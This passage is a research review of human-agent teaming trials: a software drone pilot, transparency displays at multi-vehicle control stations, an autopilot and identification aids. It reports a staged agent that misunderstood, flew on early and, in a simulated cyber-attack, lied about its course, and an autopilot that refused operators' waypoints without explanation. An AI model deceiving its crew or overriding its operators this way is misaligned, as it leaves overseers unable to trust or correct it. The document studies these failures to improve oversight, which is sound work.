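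The theory has a practical advantage, because messages leave a log. For each target, the researchers calculate a coordination score from the times at which the navigator sends the information ($t_I$), the pilot and photographer negotiate ($t_N$), and the photographer gives feedback ($t_F$):

$$\kappa = \frac{t_F - t_I}{t_F - t_N}$$

If the navigator sends the information at 0 seconds, the pilot and photographer negotiate at 120, and the feedback comes at 180, the score is 180/60, or 3. If the navigator waits until 100 seconds, the score falls to 80/60, or about 1.3. A score below 1 means the pilot and photographer negotiated before they had the navigator's information.

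A higher score isn't necessarily better. Crews that typed scored lower than crews that talked, but their mission results did not differ measurably. The score also doesn't measure content, so a navigator who promptly sends a wrong altitude gets the same score as one who promptly sends the right altitude. This matters little when everyone's information is correct, but it matters more in the later trials, where the researchers made some of the information false.

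### How the software read and wrote

The software pilot was a cognitive model, a program that imitates the steps of human thought. Its builders used ACT-R, a framework with separate modules for vision, memory, movement and current goals, and a central system that applies if-then rules to their contents. The pilot had 2,400 of these rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

One part of the program analysed the grammar of each incoming message and extracted its meaning, such as the name of a waypoint or a speed limit. Another part kept track of the situation by combining information from the messages with readings from the flight instruments. A third operated the controls, and a fourth decided whether to send a message and what to write. If the program had no restriction recorded for the next waypoint, for instance, it could send the navigator a message requesting it.

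The designers meant the software to cope with misspellings and broken grammar, but it still had trouble with the range of language the researchers themselves used in practice trials. The researchers therefore gave the navigator and photographer model sentences to follow. The navigator was to send one message per waypoint, giving its name, type, speed limit, altitude limit and radius in a full sentence each. "A=50-200" was not acceptable because the A could stand for airspeed or altitude. If the navigator typed "haere" for "H-area", the software might read it as "here".

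The instructions also warned against splitting a message. Suppose the navigator announces the next waypoint, the photographer then writes "raise altitude above 3000" about the current one, and the navigator adds that there are no restrictions. The pilot may apply the photographer's request to the wrong waypoint and then think the navigator is contradicting it. Every sentence is true, but the photographer didn't name the waypoint the altitude was for. Similarly, the captain of USS Vincennes may have received an altitude for a track number that had been reused.

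### Software, novice and expert pilots compared

The main trial had 30 crews. Ten crews had the software as pilot, ten had a novice recruited like the other participants, and ten had an experimenter who knew the task well. The experimenter followed a script that involved asking each teammate for information at the right moment and passing it on. The navigators and photographers were all novices. Each crew flew five missions in a single seven-hour session.

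Crews began each mission with 1,000 points and lost some for missed photographs and for time spent in warning or alarm states. They also received a separate efficiency score, losing points for every second the drone spent at a target and for bad or missed photographs. Experimenters also rated the crew's teamwork at each target from 1 to 5.

| Average result | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
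|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Teamwork rating | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first and last mission | 5.5 and 5.8 | 14.2 and 7.4 | 17.9 and 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The crews with software did about as well overall as the all-novice crews, and the 44-point gap between them could easily be chance in groups this small. But the crews with software were slower at the targets, and their scores fell between the first mission and the last. Only the expert's crews improved. They were also the best at handling surprises, such as a new target mid-mission. Their odds of dealing with one were about four times those of the novice crews and seven times those of the crews with software.

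The expert's success doesn't prove the theory, even though the other two seats held the same sort of beginners in every condition and only the pilot's messages followed a script. The expert also flew better, as the pilot's own score shows, and the trial can't separate the effect of better flying from that of the messages. A fourth condition, with an expert who flew well but wrote only when asked, would have been useful.

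The software's performance also depended on its teammates. In 120 test runs alongside simple programs, it averaged 889 points, more than any group of human pilots in the main trial. With people it averaged 608, and its results varied about three times as widely as the novices'. It seems to have had more trouble with people's messages than with flying.

Even the 293 points probably overstate the software's performance. In four of the 50 missions it stopped interacting with its partners, although they had written to it clearly and on time. The researchers treated those scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. That is a standard technique for data lost by accident, but these silences were failures by the software, and a commander would want the average to include them.

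### A pilot that did not volunteer information

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) write in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* that the software could communicate and identify its own needs, but did not identify its partners' needs in time. It requested the information it needed to fly to the next waypoint. But it did not anticipate that the photographer would soon need the drone's altitude, so it did not send the figure unasked.

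The crews with software sent about 15 status updates in an average mission and asked fewer than six questions about one another's status, which fits poorly with Cooke and colleagues' conclusion that these crews pulled more than they pushed. They did less of both than the other crews. The number of questions halved in the novice crews as people learned to anticipate one another but stayed flat in the crews with software. The researchers see this as a sign of immature teamwork, but the crews with software started at 5.5 questions, already below the level the novices eventually reached, so their count had little room to fall.

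The software may also have changed how its human partners behaved. The trial's journal article is *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018). Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, reports that McNeese's group thought the human partners had reciprocated the software's lack of anticipation by volunteering less themselves. He compares this with an experiment by Chiou and Lee in which people exchanging resources with an agent in a simulated hospital shared less when the agent was less cooperative. Demir and colleagues use the term entrainment for cases where one member's habits gradually reshape how the others communicate, and they count it among their most important findings. The crew with the expert pilot would be a positive example, because its status updates became more frequent over time.

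The evidence for this contagion is only suggestive. The counts cover the whole crew, so a pilot who sends few updates lowers the total even if nobody else changes. The model sentences may also have discouraged spontaneous remarks, since they covered little beyond what the pilot needed. To show that people stopped volunteering information because the agent didn't volunteer it, a trial would have to compare two agents with the same language ability, only one of which volunteered information.

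#### What the belief alone did

Some of the change may come from believing that the pilot is a machine. In another trial, with 20 crews, the pilot was always an ordinary participant in a separate room. The researchers told the pilot's partners in half the crews that the pilot was software, and told the rest that it was a person elsewhere. Average mission scores were almost identical, at 256 for the crews told it was software and 259 for the others.

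In a later analysis, *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2018) found that crews who believed their pilot was software planned less and performed worse. The two results are compatible because the later one concerns how efficiently crews processed each target. The crews who believed their pilot was software also made 696 suggestions, compared with 511 in the other crews. Cooke and colleagues read this as a need to control the machine, though the overall difference was not statistically significant. These crews also liked their pilot more than the other crews did.

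It is unclear how many people believed the pilot was software. Afterwards, the researchers asked partners in the supposed-software crews whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, and 90% said yes. The researchers admit that the question itself reveals the deception, so some partners may have become suspicious only when they read it.

#### Rigid and loose conversations

Demir and colleagues also looked for patterns in the timing of messages. They divided each mission into minutes and recorded whether each crew member had written anything in each one. They then calculated how much of the repetition in this record came in longer sequences instead of isolated moments. This measure, which they call determinism, ranges from 0% for a crew whose pattern never repeats to 100% for one whose pattern repeats perfectly.

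In the examples they published from the main trial, a crew with software scored 52% for regularity, a novice crew 34% and an expert's crew 47%. Much of the regularity in the crew with software came from minutes when all three members were silent. They conclude that the best teams fall between rigid and erratic. But the two crews in their examples from the belief trial both performed well, with scores of 46% and 78%, so a rigid rhythm doesn't always go with poor results.

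### When the pilot was wrong

Until then, the crews' main problem had been missing information. In a later trial, researchers also gave them a pilot that misunderstood, left too early and finally lied. Real software could not be relied on to fail on schedule, so a trained experimenter in another room posed as the agent and imitated its limited vocabulary. Lematta reports 22 crews of two participants each, while Demir and colleagues report 20. The crews flew ten missions over two sessions, one or two weeks apart. The first mission was normal, and each of the others contained at least two failures.

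Some failures affected automation, in this case the displays. The photographer or the pilot lost readings such as altitude and airspeed, and another crew member had to supply them. Other failures affected the software pilot's autonomy, meaning its own judgment. It fully or partly misunderstood a waypoint, or flew on before the photographer had taken the picture. In the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly the drone to an enemy site while claiming otherwise.

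A lost display is easy for its user to notice, but a misunderstanding is harder to spot, particularly because this pilot skipped what Clark and Brennan call grounding and never confirmed that it had understood a message. Its partners had to infer the problem from its behaviour, such as flying off before the photograph was taken or adjusting altitude for the wrong target. They could then repeat the waypoint information until the pilot acted on it, or order the drone back.

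During the cyber-attack, asking the hijacked pilot again where it was going would only have produced another false answer. The crew had to notice that the drone's movements contradicted the pilot's messages and then contact "intelligence", played by another experimenter, who did not rely on the pilot for information.

Demir and colleagues report that crews overcame more display failures but fewer of the agent's own failures as the missions went on, and that the crews did badly against the cyber-attack. The decline in handling agent failures is odd because the same kinds recurred, so practice should have helped. Perhaps the crews had grown used to an awkward pilot and no longer distinguished its failures from its normal behavior.

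Two crews in the final mission illustrate the difference. In the better one, all three members wrote more often during each failure, and the crew overcame the display failure, the agent's failure and the attack. The weaker crew also wrote more during the display failure, and overcame it. But during the agent's failure its navigator sent nothing, and during the attack its photographer either failed to anticipate what the others needed or didn't know that anything was wrong.

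#### Messages outside the routine

Lematta looked at the better crews' messages, set aside the routine exchanges about targets, and counted those that were new to the crew in wording, sender or recipient. For example, a navigator might copy the photographer in on waypoint details for the first time. The routine doesn't require this, but it helps the photographer plan ahead.

Lematta divided 19 crews into three groups by performance. The five best crews averaged 46 such messages per mission and overcame 1.8 failures. The seven in the middle averaged 22 messages and overcame 1.4 failures, and the seven weakest averaged 36 messages and overcame 1.1. The weakest crews sent more new messages than the middle group, though not significantly more. Trying new things is apparently not enough if the messages don't reach the person who has the answer. Only the difference between the best and middle groups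 was significant, and only at the lenient 10% threshold he had chosen for a small exploratory sample.

New messages fell from 43 in the first mission to 26 in the eighth, then rose to 45 in the tenth, which included the attack. Crews may save such messages for trouble, although the first mission had no failures. Its count was presumably high because the crews were beginners and almost everything was new to them.

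### Trust and unasked-for information

To volunteer the right fact, a teammate needs some idea of what a partner doesn't know. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues call volunteering information in this way "anticipatory pushing" and test whether it is related to trust. They ran 30 crews through one normal mission and four with failures, again with an experimenter posing as the agent. Participants rated their trust in each teammate after the first and last missions.

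People volunteered more information once things began to fail. Volunteering information was associated with trust between the two humans, but not between the humans and the agent. The navigators sent the pilot more unrequested information than anyone else received, even as trust in the pilot declined. They may have been supervising it, since a navigator who repeats a waypoint to a confused pilot is anticipating its needs without having much confidence in it.

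Bhatti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether pushing creates trust or trust encourages pushing. The normal mission also always came first, so the effects of failure are mixed with those of practice and fatigue. The claim that the humans came to trust each other more fits poorly with their finding that navigators trusted photographers less after the failures than before.

The scripted agent was designed never to volunteer information, so the trial can't show whether people would trust an agent more if it did, which is what a designer would most like to know. The participants had good reason to trust this agent less, since it had ignored their messages and, in one of the failures, deceived them.

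### How much of this concerns software

Most of the agents in these trials were people.

| Trial | Who was in the pilot's seat | Crews |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the pilot | A participant; half the crews were told it was software | 20 |
| Comparison of three pilots | Real software in ten crews, people in the others | 30 |
| Display failures, agent failures and cyber-attack | An experimenter posing as software | 20 or 22 |
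| Trust and anticipatory pushing | An experimenter posing as software | 30 |

Having a person play the agent lets researchers stage the same failure for every crew, and it is a reasonable way to study how people respond to a limited partner. But it doesn't show how often a real agent would behave as the script prescribes. Only 20 people in this programme worked with the real software, which had the language abilities of the mid-2010s, and nearly all participants in the programme were students.

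A current language model should have little trouble with "haere" or "A=50-200", so people would no longer need the model sentences. That might close some of the gap between the 889 points the software scored with simple programs and the 608 it scored with people. A language model might still not tell the photographer about an altitude change unasked, because that depends on keeping track of what the photographer doesn't know. No published trial appears to have replaced this pilot with a language model and kept the rest of the design. The task would suit a language model because it gives the agent a job of its own. In several other studies listed in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), the agent only offers a prediction or recommendation for a person to consider.

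The navigator and photographer could question the software pilot's reliability by comparing its messages with what the drone did. During the cyber-attack, they could also turn to an independent source, which was the only way to recover the mission. The software pilot could ask for missing facts about the next waypoint, but it did not ask where a fact had come from or how old it was.

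## Control-station trials in which the agent shows its reasons

The software pilot in Cooke's trials asked for what it needed but volunteered little. Engineers can design a control station so that its agent volunteers its reasons. At such a station, one operator directs several uncrewed vehicles from a screen, and the agent proposes plans that the operator accepts or rejects. The engineers decide in advance what the screen shows with each proposal, so the agent can give its reasons every time without working out what information the operator lacks. Researchers, many of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, have run trials to find out whether operators make better decisions when they see these reasons.

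### Three levels of transparency

Several of these trials use a model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model adapts Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people first notice things around them, then understand what these mean together, and then foresee what will happen next. Chen and her colleagues ask what an operator needs to know about an agent to do these three things.

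At level 1, the operator sees the agent's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 adds the predicted outcome, the chance of success and how uncertain the forecast is. For example, a screen might show that the agent proposes sending a boat to search a stretch of coast (level 1), that it chose the boat for its speed (level 2), and that the boat is predicted to arrive in ten minutes, though fog could slow it down (level 3).

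Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. But leaving out the reasons is risky, as the Patriot crew's case shows.

Chen and colleagues want transparency to produce appropriate reliance rather than more trust. An operator who sees more of an unreliable agent should trust it less. They also suggest measuring reliance by how many sources an operator consults. By this measure, an operator who looks only at the agent's advice relies on it heavily, even if she often rejects it.

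An older model by Joseph Lyons comes closer to covering provenance. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, gives one of Lyons's examples, in which a robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors to locate emergencies. If somebody tampers with the ground sensors, an operator can discount the result only if they know the robot uses those sensors, even when the result comes with a confidence figure.

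Lyons also wanted information to flow from the operator to the robot. His robot would show how it understood the division of roles, monitor the operator for fatigue or distress, and offer to take over if necessary. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2017) briefly describes a later, expanded version of the three-level model with "Teamwork Transparency", in which the agent also models its human partner. But a model of the operator's role or fatigue would not include her private evidence, which in the trials below was often a message from her commander.

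### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), by Mercado and colleagues, reports the trial with the clearest numbers. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, and plan A was the wrong choice in three of each eight.

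The agent was wrong in those missions because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. The operator received four messages before each mission, two of them relevant. For example, the agent might recommend a fast boat to search a harbour when a message has told the operator that the commander wants a quiet search. The plan would be wrong even if everything the agent showed about the boat's speed were accurate.

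The first display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons in a text box and a diagram that compared factors such as speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities. The third also showed what was uncertain, with translucent symbols and sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | All decisions correct |
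|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The percentages in the first two columns come from Bhaskara, who gives those for the plainest display as differences from the second display. The last column combines the two, weighted by how often the agent was right, which was in five missions out of eight. An operator who accepted every recommendation would have been correct 62.5% of the time, and operators with the plainest display did only about six percentage points better.

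Adding reasons improved both acceptances and rejections. Adding uncertainty hardly changed acceptances but raised correct rejections by 14 points, which accounts for about four-fifths of the overall gain from the second display to the third. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or workload with either addition.

### Why rejections matter most

When the agent is right, an operator who accepts its plan adds nothing to the result. She improves on the agent only by rejecting a wrong plan, and she makes things worse by rejecting a right one. If the agent is right in a share $r$ of cases, and the operator accepts a share $a$ of its right plans and rejects a share $j$ of its wrong ones, the team is correct in

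$$ra + (1-r)j$$

of all cases. This beats accepting everything only if $(1-r)j$, the errors she catches, is larger than $r(1-a)$, the good plans she throws away. With the rates for the plainest display, the two are equal when the agent is right 70% of the time. The break-even point rises to 84% with reasons and to 88% with uncertainty as well.

An agent that was right 95% of the time would therefore do better without these operators, even with the fullest display, because in every 100 missions they would catch about four errors but discard about ten good plans. These break-even points are only a rough guide, since people would probably reject less often once they saw how reliable the agent was. But they show how useful an operator's private information must be before her veto helps.

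The reasons presumably helped because they showed what the agent had taken into account. An operator who sees a list of speeds, ranges and sensor coverage, with nothing about a quiet search, can tell that the agent doesn't have the commander's message. The uncertainty statements may also have helped, by showing her which questions one of her messages could settle. But the fuller displays also put useful facts about the vehicles in one place, and those facts might have helped people choose better even without an agent. To separate these explanations, a trial would need a display with the same facts but no link to the agent's reasoning.

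*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) compared similar displays in a base-defence task. Participants again performed better when the display showed the agent's reasons and uncertainty, and their trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. Their workload didn't rise significantly, but they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. In an earlier experiment by Stowers's group, which Bhaskara describes, the display also stated the assumption the agent had made to deal with an uncertainty, for instance that a search would find the missing man quickly. This is useful to show a partner with different evidence, since she may know that the assumption is false.

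### When the agent gave the age of its report

Julia Wright and colleagues, whose convoy trial is also in Bhaskara's review, tested a display that showed how old the agent's evidence was. Sixty participants guided one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles through a simulated city while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Over three missions it made 18 suggestions, six of them wrong. Participants also received messages from their command and had all the information they needed to spot the errors.

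One group read only that the agent recommended a change. A second group also read the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third got the reason and the time of the report, for example one hour.

| What the agent's message contained | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 3.25 | 0.80 | 58.6 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 1.05 | 54.4 |
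| Recommendation, reason and time of report | 2.65 | 0.80 | 61.6 |

When the agent gave its reason, people accepted bad advice almost two-thirds less often, and they weren't significantly more likely to reject good advice. Adding the time of the report undid most of this benefit. The researchers think the extra detail made the situation ambiguous, so people fell back on the agent's suggestion.

This result is only thin evidence against always showing the age of an agent's information, because it comes from one trial with 20 people per condition. An age is useful only to someone who knows how fast the information goes stale. A crew can work out how far an aircraft has flown in ten minutes, but an hour-old report of fog may or may not still hold, and nothing in the message helped the participants decide. Adding "fog here usually clears within two hours" might have worked better, as might a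 way to request a newer report. An age would have been much more useful for the stale identification replies on Gettysburg.

The group that made the fewest wrong acceptances also trusted the agent least and rated the system lowest for usability. A designer who chose a display by asking people which they liked would have picked one of the two that led to more mistakes.

### A fixed display or answers on request

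All the displays so far show the same kinds of information with every plan. An operator who wonders whether the agent has allowed for the commander's message has to infer the answer from the screen. She can't tell the agent about the message either, so she can correct it only by choosing the other plan, which doesn't help if both plans are wrong. Chen and colleagues list features of a more flexible interface, including ways for operators to change the agent's assumptions and compare solutions in a "what if" mode.

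Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, surveyed the information that agents in many fields add to a recommendation. They sorted it by content, form, timing and whether the person can interact with it. They found seven kinds of content: similar past cases, the change in the inputs that would reverse the advice, the influence of each input, the agent's confidence, its track record, its uncertainty, and the logic it followed. Track record and uncertainty help a person judge how reliable a claim is, but none of the seven records where the inputs came from, how old they were, or whether two of them rested on the same observation.

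The survey also shows that researchers use "confidence" to mean different things. In one study it meant how often the agent had been right before, and in another, how closely the current case resembled the agent's training data. An operator who sees "90%" on a fixed display may not know which is meant. The difference matters because a good track record is weak evidence that the agent is right about a case unlike any it has seen. If she could ask what the number meant, a short answer would clear this up.

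NASA has tested a flight-planning aid that let users request more information. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement in the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues (2016) had 12 airline-qualified pilots act as ground dispatchers who had to divert several aircraft under time pressure. The aid recommended an airport for each aircraft. A fuller version also rated the risk of landing there and let the dispatchers request ratings for other airports. The fullest version also made the reasons for the ratings available. With more transparency, the dispatchers trusted the aid more, followed its advice more often and checked it less.

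Checking less saves time if the recommendation is right, but it makes the dispatcher less likely to notice when she knows something that conflicts with it and that the aid doesn't know. This suggests that people who are shown good reasons may stop asking questions instead of using both.

If an agent gives its reasons only on request, an operator who sees nothing wrong with a plan has little cause to ask for them. Students in the hidden-profile experiments likewise seldom drew out facts that they didn't know they were missing. But a fixed display takes time to read even when the agent is right. In Mercado's trial, operators read eight sets of reasons to catch up to three errors. With an agent that was right 95% of the time, they would read 20 to catch one. It is probably sensible to show the main assumption and the main uncertainty every time and the rest on request. This is still a guess,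 because none of these trials compared showing information to one group with letting another group request the same information.

Designers can also work through published sets of questions before they build anything. Experts who had designed software for planning military airlifts compiled one set. In *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces*, Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues (2021) applied it to a station where the operator calls a "play", much as a sports coach does, and chooses how much of it to leave to the software. The questions fall into three groups: what drives the situation, how to display information and give people control, and how the software generates and presents its solutions.

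Calhoun and colleagues concluded that the questions fitted their station well and would probably have led to much of the same design. But the station already existed, so this doesn't show that using the questions produces a better design, only that they can describe a finished one. Designers also answer such questions months or years before an operator reads a message that no one foresaw. The researchers call for more work on two-way communication and on ways for people to direct the software.

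### An autopilot that refused without explanation

In the trials described so far, the person made the final decision. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues gave some of that authority to the agent in *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*. In a simulation at the Georgia Institute of Technology, 27 participants played an intelligence analyst aboard an aircraft flown by an autonomous pilot off the coast of San Diego. They had to find hostile ships among fishing boats and freighters. The radar identified targets at a distance, but to classify a ship, the aircraft had to get close enough to use its cameras while staying out of range of hostile weapons.

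Each participant flew with four versions of the autopilot, each at two levels of workload.

| Autopilot mode | How it treated the analyst's waypoints | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Always followed them | Neutral |
| Collaborative | Accepted or refused them, without explanation | Negative |
| Collision avoidance | Followed them but steered around weapon ranges | Clear favourite |
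| Search optimisation | Followed them; suggested better search patterns on request | Neutral |

In the collaborative mode, participants disliked not learning why the autopilot had refused a waypoint. A human colleague who won't fly to a point may have seen something there, and the analyst would want to know what. Without a reason, he can't tell whether the refusal reflects a danger, a fault or just a preference for another route. In this mode he was also still responsible for keeping out of weapon range, even though the autopilot could refuse the waypoint he had chosen for that purpose.

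The trial doesn't show that an explanation would have solved the problem. It never tested an autopilot that refused a waypoint and gave its reason, so people may have objected mainly to the loss of control. Their preference for collision avoidance fits that reading because it left them in charge of navigation while the autopilot handled the weapon ranges. The National Academies committee likewise thought that people should generally have authority over the AI system, for ethical and practical reasons.

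Participants were lukewarm about the search-optimisation mode, the only one that offered advice on request. They wanted its suggested patterns to avoid weapon ranges, so their complaint was about the content of the advice. People without experience of AI were less satisfied and said they had expected more of it. Agbeyibor and colleagues caution that their design limits comparisons between the modes. They report opinions from questionnaires and interviews, and the convoy trial shows how far opinions can diverge from good decisions.

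### Clutter, delay and persuasion

Some results support critics' worry that transparent displays overload people. In a trial with a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers, which Bhaskara also reviews, participants understood the situation best when the display showed reasons and predicted outcomes, but that advantage disappeared when it also showed uncertainty. In another trial, participants who planned routes used more fuel when the display added predictions to the reasons. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that an interface seemed less usable when it showed uncertainty, although operators performed better with that information.

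But people's reports of their own workload hardly changed in any of the trials that measured it, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to rise with the amount to read. Research on ships had similar results. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 navigators with a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and performance in this work but not mental workload. The amount of information may therefore matter less than whether people can use it, since one short phrase about fog of uncertain age did more harm than a whole panel of vehicle data.

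The evidence on delay is mixed. Stowers and colleagues found slower responses, while Mercado's group and Wright's convoy trial found no significant change. Later reviews report that transparency can make people use automation more accurately without slowing them down. In Wright's trial, however, the convoy stopped and waited once a participant had acknowledged a suggestion, so taking longer to decide carried no penalty. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that researchers had yet to test whether the benefits hold under time pressure. A few extra seconds of reading are unimportant when planning a patrol but could use up much of the minute a missile crew has.

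The more serious worry is that an explanation may persuade people without informing them. If that were all it did, operators would accept more of the agent's plans, right or wrong. In Mercado's trial, operators instead got better at telling the two apart, as acceptance of right plans rose from 76% to 89% and acceptance of wrong ones fell from 45% to 19%. They also trusted the agent's decisions more, although its error rate stayed the same, so trust ratings would have been a poor measure of how the display helped them.

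The convoy trial supports the worry more strongly, because the longest message earned more trust than the shorter explanation and led to more wrong acceptances. The NASA result, more trust and less checking, could be good or bad depending on whether the advice deserved that trust. In Mercado's trial, the information behind the agent's recommendation was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Operators outside a laboratory can't count on that. Software that works from faulty sensor data, or writes a plausible explanation after the fact, could mislead an operator who had learned to trust its reasons. She would then need a way to check the raw data herself.

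Operators in these trials could judge a plan's reliability from the agent's reasons and uncertainty, which helped them reject wrong plans. But the convoy operators who also learned a report's age accepted more wrong advice than those who saw only the reason. The displays did not let operators see where a report came from or check whether it was independent of their own messages, and the agents could not ask the operators what they had read.

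## Identification aids and operators who can check the raw data

The displays in the control-station trials showed reasons that the agent's designers had selected. Some operators can also check an agent's conclusion against their own evidence. A soldier with an identification aid on his rifle can look at the figure he is aiming at, and a control-room operator can open the readings behind a diagnosis. Experiments with both kinds of aid suggest that people do not always use the evidence available to them.

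### What "unknown" means on a rifle

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises a Canadian defence research project on how soldiers tell friends from enemies. In one of the aids it covers, an interrogator on the rifle sends out a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet decodes it and replies. The aid shows "friend" if it receives a reply and "unknown" if it doesn't.

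A "friend" response is strong evidence that the target is friendly, because an enemy would need a stolen transponder to produce it. "Unknown" is weaker evidence of an enemy, because civilians and friendly soldiers with broken transponders also fail to reply. The Tornado's missing reply was weak evidence for the same reason.

The chance that someone marked "unknown" is an enemy depends on who is nearby. Suppose helmet transponders answer nine times out of ten, both in a village and at a front line without civilians. In the village, a soldier aims at 100 people, of whom 40 are friendly soldiers, 20 are enemies and 40 are civilians. The aid shows "friend" for 36 of them and "unknown" for the other 64, of whom 20, or 31%, are enemies. At the front line, he aims at 40 friendly soldiers and 60 enemies. The aid again shows "unknown" for 64 people, but 60 of them, or 94%, are enemies.

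### Telling soldiers how reliable the aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), whose work was part of the Canadian project, tested whether people use such an aid better when they know how reliable it is. Participants had to shoot simulated enemies and spare friends. To measure reliance, the researchers used signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions from uncertain evidence. In a simplified form, it gives a threshold for shooting:

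$$\beta = \frac{P(\text{friend})}{P(\text{enemy})} \times \frac{\text{cost of shooting a friend}}{\text{cost of sparing an enemy}}$$

The probabilities are conditional on the aid showing "unknown". The soldier should shoot if what he sees is at least $\beta$ times as likely for an enemy as for a friend. If 80% of figures marked "unknown" are enemies and both errors are equally bad, $\beta$ is 20/80, or 0.25. He should then shoot unless the figure's appearance is more than four times as likely for a friend as for an enemy. If only 60% are enemies, $\beta$ rises to 0.67. If shooting a friend is also ten times as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, $\beta$ rises to 6.7.

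The researchers had set the aid's reliability and the costs, so they could calculate the best threshold for shooting. They compared this threshold with how readily each participant shot, which showed whether that person relied on the aid too much or too little.

Bryant reports that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability on their own. When the researchers told them the true figure, they trusted the aid and relied on it appropriately. Those who trusted it more also relied on it more, but their beliefs about its reliability were only loosely related to how they used it. In a second experiment, changing how the aid was switched on and how it gave feedback affected trust but generally not reliance.

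Neyedli and colleagues (2011) then studied how to display the reliability. One display used a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion on a continuous scale. They also varied whether this information was part of the identification symbol or separate from it. Participants told friends and enemies apart better with the dimming graphic. They relied on the aid more appropriately when the symbol included its reliability, perhaps because they could not read the identification without also seeing how reliable it was.

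In these experiments, the experimenters knew the right figure to display. In the field, the aid would have to estimate it, and the examples of the village and the front line show how far off its estimate could be. The soldier may be the only one who knows there are civilians in the street, so he would need a way to enter that information into the aid.

#### The soldier's own eyes

A soldier who sees "unknown" can still look for a uniform, a weapon or suspicious behaviour. The Canadian project also studied how well people do this. In one experiment, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and judged whether each figure was a friend, an enemy or neutral. When their instructions led them to expect a threat, they mistook friends and neutral figures for enemies marginally more often. In another experiment, participants tended to shoot more friends when friends could have a conspicuous feature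 that normally marked enemies.

An "unknown" response from the aid may make a soldier expect an enemy. His own judgment of the figure would then depend partly on the aid, although looking for himself would probably feel like a separate check.

### Operators who could open the readings

Control-room readings can be much clearer evidence than a glimpse of a figure. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments in which engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, an alarm came on and an aid displayed a diagnosis. The student could order the repair at once or first click on gauges and graphs, which each opened for ten seconds. Meanwhile, the student had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice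 a minute.

The researchers worked out which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. Simple faults needed two readings, harder ones needed three or four, and the hardest needed two readings plus two test interventions in the system. The researchers measured checking mainly by the share of these steps a student took before ordering the repair, so a student who opened three of four necessary readings scored 75%.

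In the first experiment, 42 students worked with an aid and 14 without one. The simplest of the aid's three versions only gave a diagnosis, the next also listed the actions to take, and the most automated carried them out once the student agreed. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check it.

The aid was right 18 times in a row. During this period, students using it took 93.5% of the necessary steps and ordered the right repair almost every time, compared with about 91% for students without an aid. Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The three versions of the aid did not differ significantly.

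Students who used the aid still did better over all 19 faults. They were right about 98% of the time, compared with 91% for those without it and 95% for somebody who always accepted its diagnosis. They beat the aid because they hardly ever rejected a right diagnosis and still caught the wrong one in 24 of 42 cases. In Mercado's trial, operators rejected at least 10% of the good plans. This may be because the students could use their readings to settle whether a diagnosis was right, while Mercado's operators had to weigh a message against a plan.

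*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports a similar mix of benefit and harm in a simulated air traffic control task. Participants detecting aircraft on conflicting courses were more accurate with an aid than without one when its advice was right, and less accurate when it was wrong.

#### Looking without noticing

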